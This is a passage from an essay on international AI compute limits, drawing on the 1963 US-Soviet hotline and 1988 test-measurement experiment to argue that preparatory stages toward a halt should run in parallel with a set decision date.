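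The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so a small first step need not delay a larger one. Their 1988 joint experiment on measuring nuclear tests is an imperfect precedent for starting with technical work, because the scientists already knew which limit they had to check. Engineers who test AI monitoring equipment before anyone has chosen a limit may spend years on a measurement that the negotiators do not want.

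Supporters of a halt have the most reason to worry about a long sequence of stages. If each of the three preparatory stages took a year and the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be nearly 16 times as much computing power to control when limits began. The governments could shorten this delay by working on several stages at once. They could start registering new chips while they were still arguing about what counts as an incident, and set a date for deciding on a provisional cap. A date would make it harder to present another year of talks as progress towards a limit, though it would not force either government to agree.
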